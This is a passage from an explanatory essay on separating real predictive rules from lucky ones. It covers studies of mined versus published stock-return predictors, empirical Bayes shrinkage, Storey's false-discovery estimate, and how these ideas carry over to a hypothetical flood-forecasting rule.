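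The published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the mined ones 51%, a difference in return of 0.02 percentage points a month. A search limited to data from 1963–1980 also found patterns that journals published years or decades later, such as the poor returns of companies that invest heavily or issue new shares.

Chen and colleagues then read the papers for the reason each had given. The papers attributed 36 of the predictors to a reward for bearing risk and 117 to investors' mistakes, and took no firm position on the other 46. A reward for risk ought to last, since investors have no reason to give it up. But the risk-based predictors kept 29% of their return, compared with 58% for the others. That gap is only marginally significant because there are so few risk-based predictors. The evidence that the risk-based predictors' returns shrank is much stronger, with a p-value below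 0.001.

Financial theory seems to have let through real and worthless predictors at about the same rates as a search for high past returns did. But the study tested only explanations that journals published alongside strong past returns. A theory written down before anyone had looked at the returns might do better. The study also covers only papers published from 1973 to 2016.

The blind search worked only on suitable data. Chen and colleagues repeated it on 3,160 strategies built from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, the short codes that identify shares. The best of these earned about nothing after the original period. Choosing company accounts over ticker symbols therefore already relies on a reason, though a very general one.

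Mining the accounts was safe because far more ratios passed than chance would produce. If all 29,000 had been worthless, about 1,300 would have passed, but about 6,000 did, so at most about 22% of the passing ratios were lucky. By the same calculation, up to 70% of the successful versions of the earthquake quiet rule could be lucky.

### Estimating luck from the whole crowd

A method called empirical Bayes uses this comparison and the scores of all the rules, including the failures, to estimate how much of each rule's score is luck.

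Suppose each rule's score r, measured in standard errors, is its true quality plus luck, and luck has a variance of 1. If luck is independent of quality, the variance of the scores across all the rules is the variance of true quality plus 1. The part of the variance that reflects true quality is then

1 − 1 ÷ Var(r)

If true quality follows a bell curve centred on zero, the best estimate of a rule's quality is its score multiplied by the fraction of the variance in scores that is not due to chance. Chance alone gives the scores a variance of 1. If their variance is 9, the fraction is 0.89, and a rule that scored 4.5 has an estimated true score of 4.0. If their variance is 1, the fraction is 0, and the estimated true score of every rule is zero, including the one that scored highest.

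In *High-Throughput Asset Pricing*, Chen and Dim (2023) applied a more flexible version to 136,000 strategies built from company accounts, past returns and ticker symbols. They sorted the strategies into six families and modeled true quality in each family as a mixture of two bell curves. For every year from 1983 to 2020, they estimated the curves from the previous 20 years of returns and invested equally in the top 1% of strategies. The choice used only information available at the time.

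| | Mined, top 1% | Published predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Average return per year, 1983–2020 | 5.70% | 5.88% |
| Return relative to its variability (Sharpe ratio) | 1.46 | 2.03 |

The published strategies had an advantage because researchers chose many of them after seeing returns from the 1980s and 1990s. The mined strategies did about as well as those that the leading journals had published before 2004.

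Shrinkage did little to improve the selection. Picking the top 1% by raw past performance gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.45, almost the same as with shrinkage, because multiplying all the scores in a family by the same fraction leaves their order unchanged. Shrinkage did give more realistic forecasts of what the winners would earn. Some ticker strategies had returned 4% a year, but the method forecast about zero for all of them. Chen and Dim compared forecasts with later returns for 120 groups of strategies from 1983 to 2004, and nearly all the forecasts were within two standard errors of the returns.

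The forecasts became much worse after 2004. The top 1% earned 8.17% a year up to 2005 and 2.03% a year afterwards, while the method was still forecasting returns as high as 9% for some groups. Chen and Dim think the internet had made company accounts easy to obtain, so prices absorbed the information faster. A method that learns from the previous 20 years cannot predict such a change. They suggest that someone who understood how the internet would affect markets could have done much better, so theory can help in a way that mining cannot.

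### Carrying this over to eight floods

The flood rule's 6 hits are 4 more than expected by chance, a difference of 3.6 standard deviations. If the scores of all 200 rules have a variance of 1.2, the formula reduces that difference to a sixth of its size. The estimate falls from 6 hits to 2.7, and the probability gain falls from 3 to 1.3. The gain would be 1.7 if the variance were 1.5, and 1 if the variance were 1, which is no better than guessing.

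The analyst cannot tell these cases apart. If the 200 overlapping rules amount to 46 independent ones, their variance can fall anywhere between about 0.6 and 1.5 even when all of them are worthless. The simple formula also assumes that quality varies smoothly from rule to rule. If one rule is excellent and the other 199 are worthless, the variance is barely above 1 and the formula shrinks the excellent rule's estimated quality almost to zero. A mixture of curves could allow for a few excellent rules, but the analyst would have to estimate their share from the same 8 floods.

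Estimating the starting share directly is no easier. A method published by the statistician John Storey in 2002, which Chen and Dim also tested, counts the rules that score within one standard error of zero. Worthless rules land there 68% of the time and good ones seldom do, so

share of worthless rules ≈ share of scores between −1 and 1 ÷ 0.68

Among Chen and Dim's strategies, Storey's method identified four of the five groups that went on to earn at least 3% a year, while a method that controls false discoveries more strictly identified one. If 10 of 1,000 independent candidates were real, Storey's method would estimate on average that 99% are worthless, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. That error is too large to distinguish 10 real rules from none or from 40.

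Andrew Chen's model of research suggests that reasons stated beforehand matter most in this situation. In the model, researchers choose among 100 ideas, and readers hear about an idea only if its score is high. Good theorists can rule out bad ideas in advance, unlike bad theorists. Making researchers commit before seeing the data exposes the bad theorists, but letting them look first helps everyone find better ideas. When scores are mostly luck and good theorists can rule out the worst 98 ideas, published ideas are 30% worse if researchers look first. Looking first becomes better once the standard deviation of the scores is about 1.75 times what luck alone would produce. This ratio is about 3 for stock predictors. A variance of 1.2 among the flood rules corresponds to a ratio of 1.1, which is far into the range where committing first is better.

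The advantage also requires theorists who can tell good ideas from bad. In the same model, looking at the data first was better if even good theorists could rule out less than three-quarters of the ideas. Earthquake research gives some cause to doubt that theorists can do this, since people have counted quiet spells of both 1 year and 20 years as the same warning. One case from crash research is more encouraging. The alarms of v. Bothmer and Meister succeeded far more often once they had to meet a condition from the theory, though they directly predicted only two crashes.

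A mechanism can help more if it predicts things that happen often. If wet autumns cause floods by filling the ground with water, then the water in hill wells should be higher in January after every wet autumn, whether or not a flood comes. Forty years of well records would give 40 observations instead of 8. Floods after wet autumns should also come early in the year, before the ground has drained, and smaller rises of the river should follow the same pattern. The analyst has to write down these predictions before opening the well records, and a failed prediction would count against the explanation even if the rule still had its 6 hits. If the town later built a dam, the analyst could use the mechanism to judge whether the 400-millimetre threshold still made sense, years before there were enough new floods to test it.
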